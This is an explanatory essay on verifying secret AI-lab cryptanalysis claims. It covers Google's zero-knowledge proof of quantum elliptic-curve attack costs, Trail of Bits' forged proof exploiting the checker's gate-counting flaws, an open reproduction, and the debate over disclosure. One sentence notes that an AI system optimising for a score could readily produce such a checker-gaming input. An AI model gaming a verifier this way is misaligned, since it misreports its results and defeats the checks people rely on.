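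Two labs finding weaknesses separately would normally be strong evidence, but outsiders can't confirm that this happened. The labs also don't say whether they found the same weakness. Suppose each lab has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the other. If they found the same weakness, the chance that it isn't real is 1%, because both labs would have to be wrong. If they found different weaknesses, each has a 10% chance of not being real, and the chance that neither is real is 1%. The labs' models may also share some mistakes, which would make the 1% chance higher in both cases.

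*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that eight companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, also signed a call to migrate as soon as possible. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal". These endorsements add little evidence because they depend on the same work at the labs. If that work contained a subtle error that the NSA missed, all of this evidence would look the same.

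| Evidence | What it supports | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies confirm discoveries | People able to judge the findings took them seriously | No claim of an independent reproduction |
| Labs bring forward their own migration | The labs believe the findings | Still a plan, and they had other reasons to migrate |
| Two labs report separate findings | An error at one lab wouldn't undermine both | Only their word, and perhaps different weaknesses |
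| Eight companies urge migration | At least one other company found a briefing convincing | Depends on the same original work |

### What nobody outside can tell

None of this evidence shows which systems and key sizes are affected, how much computation an attack would take, or whether anyone has recovered a key or only estimated the work on paper. Cryptanalysts would use "weakness" for both the attack on seven-round AES, which doesn't endanger anyone's data, and the attack that recovers a HAWK-256 key in an afternoon.

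The NSA's guidance doesn't answer these questions, although some readers have treated its list of encryption methods as a clue to what the labs found. The agency tells operators to find and remove the listed methods, but according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, it doesn't claim that anyone has broken or weakened them, and none of them had been approved for US national security systems. The NSA would have had reason to tell operators to remove them even if the labs had found nothing.

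NIST published a short statement on 3 December. Soghoian points out that it names no algorithms. NIST expresses confidence in its post-quantum standards, but apparently in response to Anthropic's lattice papers, not to the private disclosures.

Reassurances from outsiders are no more informative. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. That was true of the public record, which would look much the same if the labs had a practical attack and were keeping it secret. The agencies' assessment that there is no immediate and widespread threat is better evidence, because the agencies have seen at least some of what the public hasn't.

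An organisation can still decide what to do without the details. It would eventually have to replace its older cryptography anyway because of quantum computers, so if the findings are wrong, it has mostly just moved early. If they are right and it has done nothing, it may expose data that it can't make secret again. But it can't use the findings to decide which of its systems to move first.

### Proving a claim without revealing the method

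A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) illustrates this with a program that adds two secret numbers. The prover runs the program and publishes the result, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

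The same approach works for much longer programs. To prove a claim about a secret attack, the prover writes a public program that takes the attack as a secret input and tests it. The proof shows that the prover has an input that passes the test. As with a Lean theorem, readers still have to decide whether the test covers the claim they care about.

Google's quantum computing group used such a proof in March 2026. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) gave a new estimate of how large a quantum computer would have to be to break elliptic-curve cryptography, a family of schemes that protects web traffic, Bitcoin and much else. The attack uses Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, and people have known for decades that it would work on a large enough machine.

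Babbush and colleagues gave the requirements in logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory, and Toffoli gates, basic operations that account for most of the running time. One version of the attack needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. Another needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. They estimate that either version could run in minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates required. No such machine exists yet.

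The circuits, meaning the exact lists of quantum operations, were withheld. Symbolic Software (2026) calls this a disclosure problem with "no good precedent" and considers using a zero-knowledge proof reasonable in principle.

### What Google's proof covered

The public program tested only a circuit for a single elliptic-curve point addition, a step that the attack repeats many times. Google had restricted the circuits to operations that an ordinary computer can simulate, so the program could run the secret circuit on 9,024 inputs and check every answer. It also counted the qubits, the total operations and the average number of Toffoli gates. The proof established that Google had a circuit that gave the right answer on all 9,024 inputs, with counts below the published limits.

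The program derived the test inputs from the circuit itself, so Google couldn't choose easy ones. A dishonest prover could still keep altering a faulty circuit slightly until one version passed. A circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs would pass only about once in 2^131 attempts, but one that is wrong on 0.1% would pass about once in 8,000, so the test can't rule out an error rate that low. Such rare errors matter little here, since Shor's algorithm tolerates them.

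The proof doesn't cover the calculation that extends one addition to the whole attack. A later, published version of the attack uses 28 additions. At that number, Google's two circuits would use about 76 million and 59 million Toffoli gates, which leaves 14 million and 11 million gates within the announced limits for the rest of the attack. Specialists can check this calculation from the literature.

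The proof also does not cover the physical machine. The figures of 500,000 physical qubits and a few minutes assume, among other things, that about one operation in 1,000 goes wrong. Someone who knows Google proved its estimate might easily think the proof includes these figures, which are the ones people outside the field are most likely to remember.

### The forged proof

On 17 April, about two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a proof of an apparently better circuit. The proof passed Google's original check and reported fewer qubits than either of Google's circuits, half as many operations, and no Toffoli gates. Trail of Bits had produced it by exploiting two flaws in the program that tested the circuits, not by making a discovery about quantum computing.

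The first flaw was in how the program counted gates. To save time, the program didn't check that each operation in the secret file was one of the 18 permitted kinds. Some invalid codes made it carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. The forged circuit used 5,980,691 Toffoli gates, and the program reported zero.

The second flaw let the circuit simply erase a qubit, which no quantum circuit can do because quantum operations have to be reversible. The program didn't check that an operation's inputs and output were different qubits, so Trail of Bits could reset a qubit to zero by using it for all of them. This made the circuit much easier to design. The flaws didn't directly falsify the qubit count, though, and Trail of Bits had to do some real optimisation to get from 1,288 qubits down to 1,164.

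Google fixed the program and its proof. Trail of Bits says that Google's scientific claims are unaffected, and nothing suggests that Google exploited the flaws itself. A file with carefully chosen invalid codes is very unlikely to arise by accident, but an AI system searching for whatever input gets the best score could easily produce one.

Secrecy also made the flaws more serious. If Trail of Bits had needed to publish its circuit, readers would soon have noticed the invalid operations, but nobody could have told the forgery from a real advance by looking only at the proof. Trail of Bits says it found the flaws only because Google had published a well-documented simulator and clear instructions. It argues that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust, in this case in programming languages, compilers and proof software instead of the judgement of quantum specialists.

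### An open reproduction

About two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits with almost the same requirements. They need slightly more qubits than Google's and about 11% fewer Toffoli gates, according to Ivezic (2026) in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*.

| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Evidence |
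|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | Zero-knowledge proof |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | Zero-knowledge proof |
| Trail of Bits | 1,164 | 0 reported, 6 million used | Forged proof |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Published circuit |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Published circuit |

The published circuits are better evidence of how large a quantum computer would have to be than Google's proof is, because people can inspect every operation. They also support Google's figures indirectly. An outsider reached nearly the same numbers within two months, which makes a mistake in the originals much less likely.

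Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, wrote about the experience in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*. He had wanted to publish the improvement, as with similar past work, but met objections (Gidney, 2026). According to Ivezic, Gidney now thinks that withholding the circuits failed. The main technique was already visible in a paper Google had published in October 2025. Announcing that a better circuit existed drew attention to the problem and showed other researchers that it was solvable, which can be the hardest thing to find out. Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly."

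Google withheld its method but published its figures. Anthropic and OpenAI have published neither, and they haven't named a system or a cost. This probably makes their findings harder to reproduce, but it also makes them harder to check.

### The case for secrecy

The argument for withholding an attack is that defenders need time. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, describe the usual compromise in computer security, in which the finder tells the people who can fix the flaw, waits while they do so, and then publishes. According to Trail of Bits, the usual wait for software is 30 days after a fix becomes available. Anthropic followed the same general approach when it showed the HAWK attack to the scheme's designers before publishing.

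A weakness in the mathematics of a widely used scheme is much harder to fix than a software bug. Everyone who uses the scheme has to replace it, which takes years, and some old equipment can't be updated at all. Replacing the scheme also doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded, and the NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. Publishing a method that could decrypt old recordings would do harm for as long as their contents mattered.

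Some officials apparently wanted to go further than withholding results. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the labs to pause this research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. The labs are responsible for their own security, and a pause would keep them from developing attacks that could be stolen. It is unclear whether all the labs complied. The NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

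### The case for outside checking

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, accepts the need for care in publishing but not for slower research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that people trust modern cryptography because of decades of open research, peer review and attempts to break it. Nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If the labs stopped looking, defenders would lose their warning, and adversaries could still find the same weakness. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the subject.)

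Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser's article to defend their continued research. But her argument about peer review also counts against keeping the results secret for long. Only a small group can look for errors in the December findings, whereas anyone could check Yilei Chen's 2024 algorithm, and readers found its error within eight days.

Soghoian worries more about how people act without the facts. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have promised not to discuss them, so everyone else relies on hints and rumours. Organisations could then rush their migration, which costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline. He also doubts that an intelligence agency should have so much influence over what the public learns, since the NSA benefits from weaknesses that only it knows about.

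These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Goldwasser's is mainly about whether to do the research, while the strongest argument for secrecy is about when to publish the method. The theft argument does conflict with Goldwasser's, because it applies to any research that produces a usable attack. Its strength depends on how well the labs protect their findings and how soon others would make the same discovery, and the public has little evidence on either.

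### Checking a secret finding

The finders of a practical attack can demonstrate it without revealing how it works, by recovering the private key for a public key that an outsider supplies. This would be far more convincing than any statement, but it would reveal which scheme is affected. It is also impossible if the attack needs more computation than anyone has available.

When an attack requires too much computation to run, a zero-knowledge proof can cover only the parts that a program can test. For the seven-round AES attack, such a proof could have shown that a secret program recovered all 50 planted keys, but not that accidental matches are as rare as the attack requires. An outsider who saw only the proof would have had the same doubt as a reader of the published paper, but much less information to resolve it.

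The remaining option is to show the full details to a few independent specialists and let them publish a verdict. Anthropic did something like this when it gave its lattice papers to a group of outside cryptographers before releasing them. For the December findings, reviewers could report whether an attack exists, whether anyone has run it, and roughly how much work it takes, without describing the method. Readers would then have to trust the reviewers instead of the companies that made the claim. As of 5 December, neither lab had announced such a review or given a date for publishing its methods.
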